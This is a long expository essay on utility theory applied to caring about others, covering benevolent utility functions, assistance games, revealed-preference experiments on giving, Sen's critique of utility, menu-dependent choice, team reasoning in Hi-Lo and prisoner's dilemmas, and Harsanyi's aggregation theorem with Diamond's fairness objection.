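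In *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, Bergstrom (1999) asks when such a system gives each person a single utility for every division of goods, and uses the theory of dominant-diagonal matrices to study the well-behaved cases. Roughly, the effect of each person's own utility must outweigh the combined effects of everyone else's. For Romeo and Juliet that means *ab* < 1, but the condition is stricter in larger groups. Suppose three friends each give weight 0.6 to each of the other two, and each gets 1 from their own dinner. The product of the weights for any pair is only 0.36, but if all three have utility *u*, then *u* = 1 + 1.2*u*, so *u* = −5.

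People can still love each other more than themselves. A mother may give her baby's happiness twice the weight of her own pleasures, and the equations work as long as the baby gives hers a weight below one half. When *ab* reaches 1, each person's utility can no longer be built out of the other's. "Taking into account another's preferences" gives a familiar example of too much mutual regard, in which two people each keep asking what the other wants to do. But two people can both put double weight on the other's *spaghetti*, with utilities *x* + 2*y* and *y* + 2*x*. These functions are well defined, though each person would rather the other had the last plate.

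Even when the equations work, it is easy to count the same benefit twice. In *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society*, Bergstrom (2004) describes Alice and Bob, who could pay another $250 a month to rent a larger flat with a study for her and a lounge for him. Each would pay $100 for their own room and $50 for the other to have theirs. That adds up to $300, so it looks as if they should take the flat.

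But suppose Alice would pay the $50 because she counts any gain to Bob at half its value to him. Then she must also count his share of the extra rent at half its value. If they split that rent equally, each pays $125 for a lounge worth $100, and each is worse off even before considering the other's loss. No other split benefits both, because Alice gains only if she pays less than $50 and Bob gains only if she pays more than $200. If Alice instead cares about Bob having a lounge, and not about his money, the $50 is a separate benefit and they should take the flat. She would pay the same for Bob to have a lounge in both cases, but the right decision depends on whether she cares about his welfare as a whole or about one thing in his life.

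Economists call concern for another person's utility "nonpaternalistic" because it accepts that person's own ranking of outcomes. Ray and Vohra study people who affect one another only through their utilities, whether out of love or hatred. They prove that if the system of utilities is well behaved for the whole group and for every subgroup, any Nash equilibrium is Pareto optimal. That is, if nobody can gain by changing only their own action, no joint change can make someone better off without making someone else worse off.

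Romeo and Juliet's equations show why, if we make the weights negative and turn the lovers into envious neighbours. Each earns as much as possible and would like the other to earn less. With weights of −0.5, if both give up a dollar, each loses the dollar and gets back only 50 cents' worth of relief from envy, so both are worse off. Both could gain by agreeing to earn less only if the product of the weights exceeded 1, which the theorem excludes. The theorem does not apply to ordinary prisoner's dilemmas, where one player's action harms the other directly. Ray and Vohra do not claim that games of their kind are common.

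### Helping someone whose preferences are unknown

Romeo knows what Juliet wants and how happy she is. In an assistance game, a model that computer scientists devised for machines that work for people, the helper has the same utility function as the person it helps, but only that person knows what the function is. The helper assigns a probability to each possible utility function and updates these probabilities based on what the person says and does.

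The set-up also applies to human helpers. Suppose a daughter is considering ordering ready meals for her ageing father. She thinks there is a 0.7 chance that he would be glad of them, which would be worth 6 to him, and a 0.3 chance that he would hate them, which would be worth −8.

| | He would be glad (0.7) | He would hate them (0.3) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order the meals | 6 | −8 | 1.8 |
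| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let him decide | 6 | 0 | 4.2 |

Letting him decide has an expected utility 2.4 higher than ordering the meals, because it avoids an expected harm of that size (0.3 × 8). She should ask him unless the question would annoy him by more than 2.4. But a helper of this kind defers only while it thinks it might be wrong. If she were certain he'd be glad of the meals, asking would gain nothing, and any annoyance would be a reason not to ask.

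The benefit of asking also depends on how well he knows his own good. If his answer is wrong with probability *e*, letting him decide is worth 4.2 − 6.6*e*, so she does better by ordering without asking if *e* is above about 0.36. But she needs a standard other than his answer to judge whether it is wrong, and the model allows any standard. The same problem arose with the compulsive gambler, and uncertainty about preferences does not solve it.

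Not everyone could be a helper of this kind, either. If the daughter wants only what her father wants, and he wants only what she wants, then *A* = *B* and *B* = *A*. Any number satisfies both equations, so neither has a reason to choose anything.

### Whether people give consistently

All these functions apply only if a person's giving follows from stable preferences. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, tested this on 176 students from economics courses. Each student divided tokens between themselves and an anonymous other student under eight budgets, or eleven in the last session. A token was worth one to four points, often more to one student than to the other, and each point was worth ten cents. The experimenters picked one decision at random and paid both students accordingly.

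The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids certain inconsistent choices. Suppose a student divides 60 tokens between himself and another person. In one round, each token is worth two points if he keeps it and one if he gives it away. He keeps 10, so he gets 20 points and the other person gets 50. In another round, each token is worth one point if he keeps it and two if he gives it away. He keeps 50, so he gets 50 points and the other person gets 20. In each round, he could have produced the other round's result with only 45 tokens, so no sensible utility function fits both choices. GARP also rules out longer cycles of choices that are inconsistent in the same way. On budgets like these, choices satisfy GARP exactly when some well-behaved utility function could have produced them.

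Eighteen of the 176 students broke GARP or a stricter version of it. For most of them, an arbitrarily small change in their choices would have removed the violation. Only three, or 1.7 per cent, had violations that Andreoni and Miller counted as serious. To check that the test was not too easy to pass, they simulated 50,000 people choosing at random. Of these, 78 per cent broke the axioms on the eight budgets and 95 per cent on the eleven budgets.

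The students were consistent in quite different ways. Forty kept everything, twenty-five always equalised the payoffs, and eleven gave the tokens to whoever would get more points from them. The other 57 per cent were close to one of these patterns. The students also gave more when they had to give up less. They passed on average 12.7 of 60 tokens when giving a point meant losing two, and 19.4 when it meant losing half a point.

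Another part of the experiment is hard to reconcile with Fehr and Schmidt's function. Andreoni and Miller gave the 34 students in the last session fixed allocations, such as 10 tokens for the student and 130 for another person, and let them choose how much each token was worth, from nothing to ten cents. At ten cents, the student got $1 and the other person got $13. Fehr and Schmidt's function predicts that anyone with an α above one twelfth would reduce the value to nothing in this example, since every 10 cents they received put them another $1.20 behind. A person who refuses two dollars out of ten in the ultimatum game must have an α above one third, so the prediction applies to them too. Eight students reduced the value at least once, mostly when they were behind, but only one ever reduced it to nothing.

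Different people took part in those experiments, so this isn't a strict contradiction. A likely explanation is that another player makes the low offer in the ultimatum game, while here the experimenter set the allocation. Fehr and Schmidt accept that intentions matter, but they did not model them explicitly because this would have made the theory much harder to apply.

The experiment tested preferences over divisions of money, not over gambles, so a student could satisfy GARP perfectly and still violate independence. It therefore does not show that people who give are expected utility maximisers in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. The design also assumed something like independence. The students knew that only one decision would count, so each faced a lottery over all their decisions, and it is safe to analyse those decisions separately only if that assumption holds.

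Consistent giving also leaves the motive open, because a student who wants to look fair can choose as consistently as one who wants the other person to have the money. When a point was worth the same to both, the students gave away 23 per cent of the money. Andreoni and Miller mention two other studies that used a "double blind" procedure for stricter anonymity, in which people gave only 9 and 15 per cent. Some of the giving in ordinary experiments may therefore be an effort to look fair.

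### When the idea of another's good changes

Richard Ngo grants that expected utility is useful in simple settings, particularly for one-off choices among fixed options, but he thinks it has two defects as an account of agency. The first is that it treats goals and beliefs as entirely separate, even though agents express both in the same concepts and both change when those concepts change.

*‘Theories of Values’ and ‘Theories of Agents’* describes the standard view that evidence changes an agent's beliefs but usually not its preferences. On this view, an agent should normally resist changes to its preferences, because with different ones it would do less to satisfy those it has now. But if it has defined its preferences in terms that turn out not to fit the world, it must rework them. One of the paper's two speakers suggests that every change of belief is also a change of values, though often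 too small to show in the agent's behaviour, and expects such changes to continue throughout an agent's life, not only while it is growing up.

Suppose the daughter thinks of her father's good as his health. Ready meals score 8 and his own cooking scores 5. Then a friend remarks that the kitchen is the only part of the house where he is still in charge. She comes to believe that being in charge is part of his good, and worth 6, so his own cooking now scores 11.

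If she wanted her father's good all along, whatever that might be, then only her beliefs have changed, and the theory handles this easily. If the friend is right with probability *q*, her father's own cooking is worth 5 + 6*q*, and she should let him cook once *q* is above one half. But if she wanted his health, her preferences have changed. By her old utility function, the conversation lowered utility by 3 points and she should have avoided it, which is absurd when she has just learned something about her father.

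The first description is surely better, because people who want another's good rarely have a complete idea of what it is. But it requires her to have already given the friend's view some probability. If it had never occurred to her that being in charge of a kitchen could matter, she had no probability for the friend's remark to raise. Ngo is right, at least, that the theory doesn't explain how she came to have the idea, though it can describe what she should do with it once she has it.

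Letting the father decide avoids part of the problem. His daughter needs only to think there is some probability that he would refuse the meals to see the value of asking, and he can then refuse for a reason she has never thought of. This doesn't work for a baby or anyone else who cannot answer.

Ngo also complains that agents often act on heuristics they learned by trial and error, before they have any idea why these work. He thinks model-free reinforcement learning describes this better. The agent keeps a score for each action and adjusts it after each result, without any model of how the action produces the result. Suppose a new parent picks up the baby whenever it cries. The score for doing so starts at 0, each success counts as 1, and each time the score moves a fifth of the way towards the latest result. After ten successes the score is about 0.89, and she has a firm habit without needing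 any view about whether the baby was hungry.

An observer could still find beliefs and utilities that fit her behaviour. But an expected utility maximiser with her goals would stop picking the baby up as soon as a doctor convinced her that it now sleeps better when left to settle, while her habit would take three bad nights to wear off, if each counts as −1. Real parents presumably do some of both, and much everyday kindness may be habit, with the reasons added later if at all.

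### Whether the theory needs to fit real agents

Some researchers in AI safety reply that expected utility suits ideal agents, and that nobody should expect an equally neat theory of agents with limited time and computing power. There may just be different models for different aspects of agency, which share some general principles. If so, the defects that Ngo points out aren't evidence that a better general theory exists.

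Critics answer that flaws in a theory usually have been such signs. One of them adds that a proper theory of limited agents should become the theory of ideal agents as the limits are relaxed, much as newer theories in physics recover the older ones in special cases. Defenders reply that this shows what a neat theory would have to look like if there were one, but not that there is one, and they seem to be right. But failing to see how a general theory could exist is weak evidence against it. Biologists before Darwin, for example, had catalogued many species, but few of them could have said which idea they were missing.

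The appeal to ideal agents is a more convincing reason to leave out habits than to leave out changes in concepts. An agent that could immediately work out the consequences of every action would not need habits, so expected utility loses little by omitting them. To avoid revising its idea of someone's good, however, an agent would have to start with every possible view of that good. More computing power would help it compare the views it had, but the daughter's difficulty was that she lacked the right one.

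## Sen's objection to utility, and reasoning as a group

The daughter who lets her father keep his kitchen might enjoy seeing him content, think he has a right to decide, or want to avoid a quarrel. A utility function can fit her behaviour in each case. Amartya Sen accepted this, but objected that economists treat her utility as a measure of what is good for her. He later argued that reasonable people sometimes choose in ways that no utility function over their options can fit.

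### Choice and welfare in "Rational Fools"

In his 1977 essay, Sen starts from a definition of preference that was common in economics. If someone takes *x* when they could have had *y*, they "reveal" a preference for *x*. Economists represent such preferences with a utility function and then treat it as a measure of the person's welfare. These definitions alone imply that anyone who chooses consistently is maximising their own welfare, even someone who gives away everything they own, regardless of how that person feels.

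Sen tells a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large one. The first complains that this is unfair. The second asks which apple he would have taken, and the first says the small one. The second replies that the first has nothing to complain about, because he got the small one.

This reply assumes that a boy who would choose the small apple must be better off with it. That would be true if his reason were sympathy, because then his friend's pleasure in the large apple would please him too, whoever chose. But his anger suggests that he wanted the large apple and would have left it only because he thought he should, which Sen calls commitment.

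Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, list self-interest, sympathy and commitment as the three motives in Sen's argument. A utility function that measures welfare can include the first two, since one person's welfare may depend on another's, as Romeo's does on Juliet's. A utility function can also represent the choices someone makes out of commitment, but then it can't also measure their welfare.

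Sen was willing to assume self-interest when people buy private goods such as bread, but not when they pay for a road or a park that everyone can use. Suppose a town asks its residents how much a new park is worth to them and charges each the amount they name. A woman who values the park at $50 could say $10, and the town would probably still build it. If she says $50, an economist who infers her welfare from her choice must conclude that paying the extra $40 made her better off, when more likely she just didn't want to lie.

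Sen complained that economists use a single ranking of options to represent a person's interests, their welfare, their view of what they ought to do, and what they actually do. He thought a person with only one such ranking would be a fool, which is why he titled the paper "Rational Fools". He proposed that the theory allow several rankings and a ranking of those rankings, so that it could describe a smoker who wishes he enjoyed smoking less.

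In *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference*, Hausman (2005) agrees with Sen that choices do not define preferences, but argues that economists need only one notion of preference. On his view, a preference compares options in light of everything that matters to the person. A parent who could put in earplugs but gets up for the baby therefore prefers getting up, because her sense of duty outweighs her comfort. Hausman thinks economists should study how such factors combine.

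This disagreement is partly about words. Hausman's usage suits decision theory better, since the parent has to either get up or stay in bed, and only an overall ranking can settle which. But adopting it means accepting Sen's main point that people who get what they prefer aren't necessarily better off, because preferences then include duty.

### Choices that depend on the menu

Hausman's overall ranking would be of little use if it changed whenever another option became available. Sen's later work describes people whose rankings seem to change this way.

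Suppose a polite guest can take a slice of cake weighing 60 grams or one weighing 90 grams, and takes the smaller. If there is also a slice of 120 grams, she takes the 90-gram slice, since it is no longer the largest. Write *C*(*S*) for the option that a person chooses from a menu *S*. Her choices are

*C*({60, 90}) = 60

*C*({60, 90, 120}) = 90

The guest's choices break a condition called contraction consistency, which says that someone who chooses an option from a menu should still choose it after we remove some of the other options. She chooses the 90-gram slice from the three, but switches to the 60-gram slice when we take away the 120-gram one. No utility function over slices can fit both choices, because the first requires the 90-gram slice to have higher utility than the 60-gram slice, and the second requires the reverse. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms don't mention menus, but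 they start from an agent preferring one lottery to another, which already assumes that the comparison doesn't depend on what else is available.

*Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) gives an example that has the same formal pattern as the guest's choices but looks much less sensible. Someone chooses apple pie over brownies, but switches to brownies on hearing that there is also crème caramel. Sen (1993) argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that we therefore can't tell from the choices alone whether they are consistent. We also have to know something about the person's objectives, values or norms. Two statements can contradict each other on their own, but taking one slice today and another tomorrow conflict only given some view of what the guest is trying to do.

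Some cases of menu dependence are easy to explain because the diner learns something from the menu. The game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described a diner who orders chicken when the choice is steak or chicken, but steak when frog's legs are also available. A likely explanation is that he takes frog's legs as a sign of a good cook. Suppose chicken is worth 5 to him anywhere, and steak is worth 10 from a good cook and 0 from a bad one. If he thinks there is a 0.4 chance that the cook is good, steak has an expected value of 4 and he orders chicken. If seeing frog's legs on the menu raises that chance to 0.8, steak has an expected value of 8 and he orders it. Only his beliefs have changed, not his preferences. This kind of explanation doesn't work for the guest, who learns nothing about the 90-gram slice from seeing a bigger one.

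### Redescribing the options

Defenders of utility theory usually reply that such examples describe the options incompletely. One way to complete the cake example is to say who eats the rest. Suppose a host chooses first and a visitor then takes the largest slice left. The host wants cake, but she values each gram the visitor eats twice as much as a gram she eats herself.

| Slices on the plate | Host takes | Visitor takes | Host's utility |
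|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 90 | 60 | 90 | 60 + 2 × 90 = 240 |
| 60, 90 | 90 | 60 | 90 + 2 × 60 = 210 |
| 60, 90, 120 | 60 | 120 | 60 + 2 × 120 = 300 |
| 60, 90, 120 | 90 | 120 | 90 + 2 × 120 = 330 |
| 60, 90, 120 | 120 | 90 | 120 + 2 × 90 = 300 |

She takes the smaller of two slices and the middle one of three, as the polite guest did, and she is maximising an ordinary utility function. Her choices seemed inconsistent only because we described the outcome as the slice on her own plate, although she also cared about what the visitor got.

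However, someone whose parents taught her never to take the largest slice would do the same even if the rest of the cake were going in the bin. To fit her behaviour, we have to include the menu in the outcome, so that "90 grams, the largest slice" and "90 grams, not the largest slice" are different outcomes with different utilities. This description is still testable, because it predicts that she will take the second largest of four slices.

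But we can do this for any behaviour, and a theory that always allows it rules nothing out. Suppose we describe each outcome as an option together with the whole menu, and give it a utility of 1 if the person chooses that option from that menu and 0 if not. The dessert eater is then consistent too, because "brownies when there is crème caramel" and "brownies when there isn't" are different outcomes. No outcome appears on two menus, so contraction consistency never applies. Even someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea counts as consistent, because tea instead of coffee is a different outcome from tea instead of water.

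Defenders can limit the descriptions to plain facts that the person needs to apply their rule. Being the largest slice is such a fact, but being a greedy choice is a judgment. This limit isn't enough, because the number of desserts is also a plain fact, and someone could have a rule about it. The philosopher John Broome suggested a stricter limit, under which two outcomes count as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. This excludes the dessert eater unless he can give a reason why crème caramel matters, but somebody then has to judge which reasons are good enough. So the cake case doesn't refute utility theory, but defending the theory requires the outside standards that Sen said we would need.

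Redescription also creates preferences that nobody could reveal by choosing. The polite guest must be able to compare 90 grams as the largest slice with 90 grams as the middle one, but no plate can contain both. Hausman can accept this because he doesn't define preferences by choices, but it is awkward for economists who do.

### Paying to leave unseen

Andreoni and Miller's students played a dictator game, in which the receiver has to accept whatever the other person gives. Economists have often explained such gifts by concern for the receiver or for fairness. In *What you don't know won't hurt me*, Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006) tested whether givers would pay to avoid the game.

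At Carnegie Mellon University, 40 students (the "dictators") each decided how to divide $10 with an anonymous student in the same room. They expected the experimenter to show the receiver the instructions, so that the receiver would know what the dictator had decided and that there had been $10 to share. Before this happened, each dictator got an unexpected offer to take $9 and leave, in which case the receiver would get nothing and never hear about the game. Eleven of the 40 dictators accepted.

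A second study repeated this with 21 new dictators and had another 24 play a private version. In the private version, the receiver got any gift with a note thanking them for their time and calling the money an additional payment. Whether or not the dictator left, the receiver wouldn't know that anyone had chosen to give it.

| | Dictators | Planned to give something | Average planned gift | Took the $9 |
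|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 40 | 27 | $2.40 | 11 |
| Second study, ordinary game | 21 | 16 | $2.67 | 9 |
| Second study, private game | 24 | 13 | $1.79 | 1 |

The fall from nine exits in 21 to one in 24 is very unlikely to be due to chance, although the difference in average gifts might be. The fall in exits also weakens the explanations that dictators left because they disliked having to decide or because they thought the experimenter wanted them to, since they should then have left the private game too.

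A utility function can't explain why someone would take the $9 if the function depends only on the two payments and rises with at least one of them without falling with the other. A selfish person could have kept $10, and someone who wanted the receiver to have money could have kept $9 and given $1. Fehr and Schmidt's model, in which people dislike inequality, doesn't explain the choice either, because keeping $10 is worth 10(1 − β) and leaving with $9 is worth 9(1 − β), which is always less.

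Dana and colleagues suggest a utility function that includes what the dictator thinks the receiver expects:

*U* = *X* − *m* − *a*|*e* − *m*|

Here *X* is the money the dictator starts with, *m* is the gift, *e* is the amount the dictator thinks the receiver expects, and *a* measures how much the dictator minds departing from *e*. If *e* is $5, the utilities are as follows.

| *a* | Keep $10 | Give $5 | Take $9 and leave |
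|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5 | 5 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 5 | 9 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 9 |

Leaving is worth 9 because a receiver who has never heard of the game expects nothing. The person in the last row would give half the money if leaving weren't an option, but prefers to leave. The person in the middle row would otherwise keep everything, but still pays a dollar to leave and avoid letting the receiver down. This is another redescription, since it adds the receiver's expectations to the outcome. But it led Dana and colleagues to make the testable prediction that fewer people would leave the private game.

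Across the two ordinary games, 43 dictators planned to give something, and 17 of them took the $9 instead. Care for the receiver can't explain why those 17 left. Only three of the 20 who left had planned to give nothing, and they might have paid a dollar out of kindness, to spare the receiver from learning that the dictator gave nothing. Shame explains the exits well, particularly as they almost disappeared when the receiver wouldn't know about the game.

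Following a norm could also explain the behavior. Someone who thinks people should share when others know they have money to share can leave without breaking that norm, though leaving would break a norm of sharing any windfall. The experiment doesn't separate the first kind of norm from shame, and the two may often occur together.

Dana and colleagues do not deny that some people care about the receiver. In their model, anyone who would give more than a dollar prefers to take the $9, so the model does not easily explain why 26 people planned a gift and stayed, unless they meant to give only a dollar. The 13 people who planned a gift in the private game are the most likely to have cared about the receiver, since the receiver couldn't blame or thank them and none of them withdrew the gift. But they may have followed a norm of sharing windfalls or wanted to look good to the experimenters.

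People sometimes avoid learning that someone needs help, too. Dana and colleagues describe a 1973 study in which a caller with an African American accent told white Americans that he had dialled a wrong number with his last dime, then asked them to ring for a tow truck. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to help if they heard the request, but also more likely to hang up before he could make it. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007), people could leave the link between their actions and the results uncertain. When they could click a button to find out how their choice would affect the other person, many didn't, and they behaved less fairly. Other researchers found the same when they repeated the experiment with stricter anonymity.

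These results support Sen's claim that choices are poor evidence of motives. But they also suggest that commitment is rarer than generous behaviour makes it seem. If shame is unpleasant, a dictator who gives $5 to avoid it is looking after her own welfare.

### Acting on someone else's goals

Sen also made a more radical claim about commitment, that a person can rationally act on goals that aren't their own. In his example, a passenger has the window seat on a sunny flight, and his neighbour asks him to pull down the shade so that the neighbour can see his computer game better. The passenger thinks the game is silly and would rather his neighbour read the news, but pulls down the shade anyway. In *Why exactly is commitment important for rationality*, Sen argues that people who live together have reasons to consider one another's goals, and that rational people may also follow rules that go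 beyond pursuing their own goals.

The philosopher Philip Pettit objects that this makes action hard to understand. He accepts that commitments can change a person's goals. If the passenger comes to want his neighbour to have what he asked for, then pulling down the shade serves a goal of his own, though not a selfish one. But Pettit rejects the idea that a commitment can replace a person's goals without becoming one of them. Acting intentionally means acting for some purpose, and if the purpose isn't the passenger's own, it isn't clear why he moves his arm.

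Pettit seems to be right that the passenger has some goal, but it need not be the same as his neighbour's. The passenger only wants his neighbour to be able to do what he has chosen. If he had adopted the goal of winning the game, he might offer advice, or be disappointed when his neighbour got bored and switched it off. His aim is like that of the parents Gopnik describes, who help children achieve goals that the parents don't share. A utility function can include such an aim, as long as it ranks outcomes by whether the neighbour gets to pursue his goals and not by how good those goals are.

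### From "I" to "we"

People sometimes act on goals they share as a group. The economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach, and later the philosopher Natalie Gold, developed a theory of this called team reasoning. A person who reasons this way asks "What should we do?" and then does their part, instead of asking "What should I do, given what the others will probably do?" Team reasoning treats the group as the chooser, whereas all the functions for Romeo, Juliet and the dictators change only what each individual chooser wants.

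Their main example is a game called Hi-Lo. Suppose a brother and sister have agreed to meet for lunch but forgot to say where, and neither has a phone. They could go to a good café or a poor canteen. Lunch together is worth 10 to each of them at the café and 4 at the canteen. If they go to different places, they each get 0.

| | Sister goes to café | Sister goes to canteen |
|---|---|---|
| Brother goes to café | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
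| Brother goes to canteen | 0, 0 | 4, 4 |

Almost anyone would say they should both go to the café, but standard game theory doesn't imply this. If the brother thinks his sister will go to the café with probability *p*, the café is worth 10*p* to him and the canteen 4(1 − *p*), so he should go to the café if *p* is greater than 2/7. To find *p*, he has to work out what she will do, which depends on what she thinks he will do, and so on. Both going to the café and both going to the canteen are Nash equilibria.

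Making them care more about each other, by adding the other's good to each one's utility function, wouldn't solve the problem. If each gives the other's lunch half the weight of their own, the payoffs become 15, 6 and 0, and the brother should still go to the café only if *p* is greater than 2/7. The threshold is the same for any positive weight, because their interests already coincide.

Team reasoning solves this problem quickly. The brother and sister can go to the café together, go to the canteen together, or miss each other. Going to the café together is best for them as a pair, so each should go there. Gold and Sugden set out a version of this argument which requires that each identifies with the group, that each wants what is best for it, and that one combination of actions is best. In practice, each also needs some reason to think that the other is reasoning the same way.

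Behavioural economists have a simpler explanation of why people choose the café. If the brother thinks his sister will pick a place at random, the café is worth 5 to him and the canteen 2. If she expects him to think like this, she will go to the café too. Some people may well decide this way, so choosing the café is weak evidence of team reasoning. But it is an odd justification, because it starts by assuming that one of them isn't thinking, and two people who know each other to be sensible should find the problem at least as easy.

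### When the other person may not think as "we"

Bacharach assumed that each person has some probability, *w*, of reasoning as a member of a team. A team reasoner looks for the plan that would be best for the group if only the team reasoners followed it, given what everyone else will do.

Suppose that a sibling who isn't thinking as "we" goes to the canteen out of habit. If team reasoners go to the café, the pair get lunch there when both are team reasoners, which has probability *w*². They get lunch at the canteen when neither is, which has probability (1 − *w*)². Otherwise they miss each other. The plan is therefore worth

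10*w*² + 4(1 − *w*)²

to each of them, on average. A plan for team reasoners to go to the canteen is worth 4, since everyone then ends up there. The café plan is better when *w* is greater than 4/7, or about 0.57.

This can differ from what either sibling would conclude alone. Let *w* be 0.35, and suppose the brother expects his sister to go to the café if she thinks as "we". Reasoning only for himself, he values the café at 10 × 0.35 = 3.5 and the canteen at 4 × 0.65 = 2.6, so he goes to the café. But the café plan is worth only about 2.9 to each of them, less than the 4 they would get by always going to the canteen. He takes her plan as fixed, while a team reasoner considers changing both plans at once.

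The theory also applies when people's interests conflict. Suppose the siblings share the work of looking after their father. If both do their share, each gets 4. If only one does, that one gets 0 and the other gets 5. If neither does, they pay for help and each gets 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each sibling does better by not doing their share, whatever the other does.

One might expect enough generosity to solve this, but it may not. If each sibling wants to maximise the total for both, the possible totals are 8 if both do their share, 5 if only one does, and 6 if neither does. A sibling who expects the other to do nothing should then do nothing too, because 6 is more than 5. They have turned the dilemma into something like Hi-Lo, and two wholly unselfish people could get stuck with the worse result. Team reasoners who can rely on each other would both do their share. If anyone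 who isn't a team reasoner does nothing, the average payoff when team reasoners do their share is

4*w*² + 2.5 × 2*w*(1 − *w*) + 3(1 − *w*)²

This exceeds 3, the payoff when nobody does anything, if *w* is greater than one half.

The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky found a pattern in prisoner's dilemmas that may involve team reasoning. Three per cent of players cooperated when they knew the other player had refused to, 16 per cent when they knew the other had cooperated, and 37 per cent when they didn't know what the other had done. Perhaps people think about what "we" should do until they know the other's choice, and then about what "I" should do. But someone who cooperates as part of a team should be more willing to do so after learning that the other has done their part, so simple versions of the theory don't easily explain the drop from 37 to 16 per cent.

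Team reasoning also has the same kind of problem as redescription. If we can say after the fact that people who cooperated thought as "we" and people who didn't thought as "I", the theory can fit any result. To avoid this, it needs an account of when people start to think as a group. Bacharach suggested that they tend to do so when they see that they have interests in common and that none of them can be sure of serving those interests alone. Researchers can test this suggestion, but it doesn't specify *w* for a particular brother and sister.

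### Serving a group and caring about its members

The payoffs for the siblings include what each gains and loses, but not what happens to their father. A plan that is best for the two of them might leave him with paid helpers he dislikes. We could change the payoffs so that his good counts too, and the siblings could then reason together about how to look after him. But they would have to care about him first, because team reasoning doesn't determine what a group should value.

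People can also serve a group without caring about the others in it. A footballer may pass to a teammate he can't stand because that gives the team its best chance of scoring. If the teammate breaks a leg and can't play again, wanting to win gives the footballer no further reason to help him, whereas a friend would still visit him in hospital.

In Sugden's later work, the members of a team aim at mutual benefit, so that everyone does better than they would without the arrangement. This protects members from plans that sacrifice them for a larger total benefit. But it leaves out much of what carers do, because a carer often gives something up and gets nothing back. People can also care about someone with whom they have no joint plan. A mother whose grown son has stopped speaking to her may still want his life to go well, and may stay away because he wants her to.

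A baby isn't a team reasoner either, so the parent who wakes at two in the morning can't rely on it to do its part in a plan. But she could use team reasoning with the other parent. If both get up, both will be tired the next day, and if each waits for the other, the baby goes hungry. Both may care about the baby as much as anyone could and still get this wrong. Thinking as "we", they could agree to take alternate nights, and the one whose turn it is would get up.

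## Weighing several people's interests: two axioms under dispute

Two parents who agree to take turns getting up at night must first judge that this is better than one of them getting up every time. Team reasoning doesn't tell a group how to compare plans when each is better for a different member. The economist John Harsanyi proved that a group has little freedom in how it makes such comparisons if its preferences satisfy the same axioms as an individual's. Critics of his conclusion have questioned two of those axioms in particular, independence and completeness.

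### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, assumed that each member of a group has preferences over lotteries that satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and that the group's own preferences satisfy them too. He added a condition called Pareto indifference: if every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. It follows that the group's utility function is a weighted sum of its members' utility functions,

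*w*(*x*) = *a*₁*u*₁(*x*) + *a*₂*u*₂(*x*) + ... + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ(*x*) + *b*

where the *a*s are fixed weights and *b* is a constant. As Epstein and Segal (1992) explain in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, all the weights can be positive if the group also prefers whatever is better for someone and worse for nobody.

To see why the sum appears, suppose a parent has two children who each care only about getting a biscuit. Let the parent's utility be 0 if neither gets one, *a* if only her daughter does, and *b* if only her son does. She could toss a coin and give both children a biscuit on heads and neither on tails, or she could give only her daughter a biscuit on heads and only her son one on tails. Each child has half a chance of a biscuit either way, so both are indifferent between the two options, and the parent must be too. Half her utility when both get biscuits therefore equals half of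 *a* plus half of *b*, so that utility must be *a* + *b*.

A parent might prefer the both-or-neither toss for the biscuits because it never leaves one child watching the other eat. Harsanyi's assumptions rule out this preference, because they require the parent to be indifferent between two options whenever both children are.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) point out in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that earlier utilitarians such as John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick took it for granted that one should add up people's well-being. It is disputed whether Harsanyi gave them the argument they lacked, and Sen was among those who doubted it. The utilities in the theorem represent preferences over lotteries, which needn't measure well-being. A cautious child might prefer one biscuit for certain to a coin toss between three and none, so that three biscuits have less than twice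 the utility of one, and still enjoy three biscuits three times as much. The theorem also doesn't settle how much weight each person's utility gets, and it assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities.

The Pareto condition links a group's preferences to those of its members. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that a group whose preferences only slightly violate this condition still comes close to maximising a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Anyone who wants a very different result has to reject one of the other assumptions.

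### Diamond's objection

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, a comment on Harsanyi's paper, objected to applying independence to a group. Suppose a government must give an indivisible good to one of two people with equal claims to it. If the government is indifferent about which of them gets it, independence requires it to be indifferent between choosing one of them outright and tossing a coin. Many people would prefer the coin toss because it gives both claimants a fair chance.

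*Fairness and risk attitudes* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2023) uses the example of a single kidney and two patients who need it equally and have waited equally long. Epstein and Segal recall the court case of Holmes, a seaman who helped throw passengers out of an overloaded longboat after his ship sank in 1841. The judge held that the crew should have drawn lots, partly because lots guard against partiality. That reason is compatible with Harsanyi's theorem, since a lottery that prevents favouritism leads to better outcomes, but Diamond's objection concerns cases where the person deciding is already impartial.

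John Broome and others reply by redescribing the outcomes, as defenders of utility theory did for the guest who wouldn't take the largest slice of cake. "She gets the kidney after a fair draw" and "she gets the kidney because the doctor picked her" become different outcomes, and preferring the draw no longer violates independence. Bradley and Stefánsson see some truth in this, but point out that someone still has to say how to redescribe the outcomes and whether this can be done without contradiction. One difficulty is that the axioms apply to lotteries with any probabilities, so the doctor would need a preference about an option in which one patient is certain to win a fair draw, but a draw that one patient is certain to win isn't fair.

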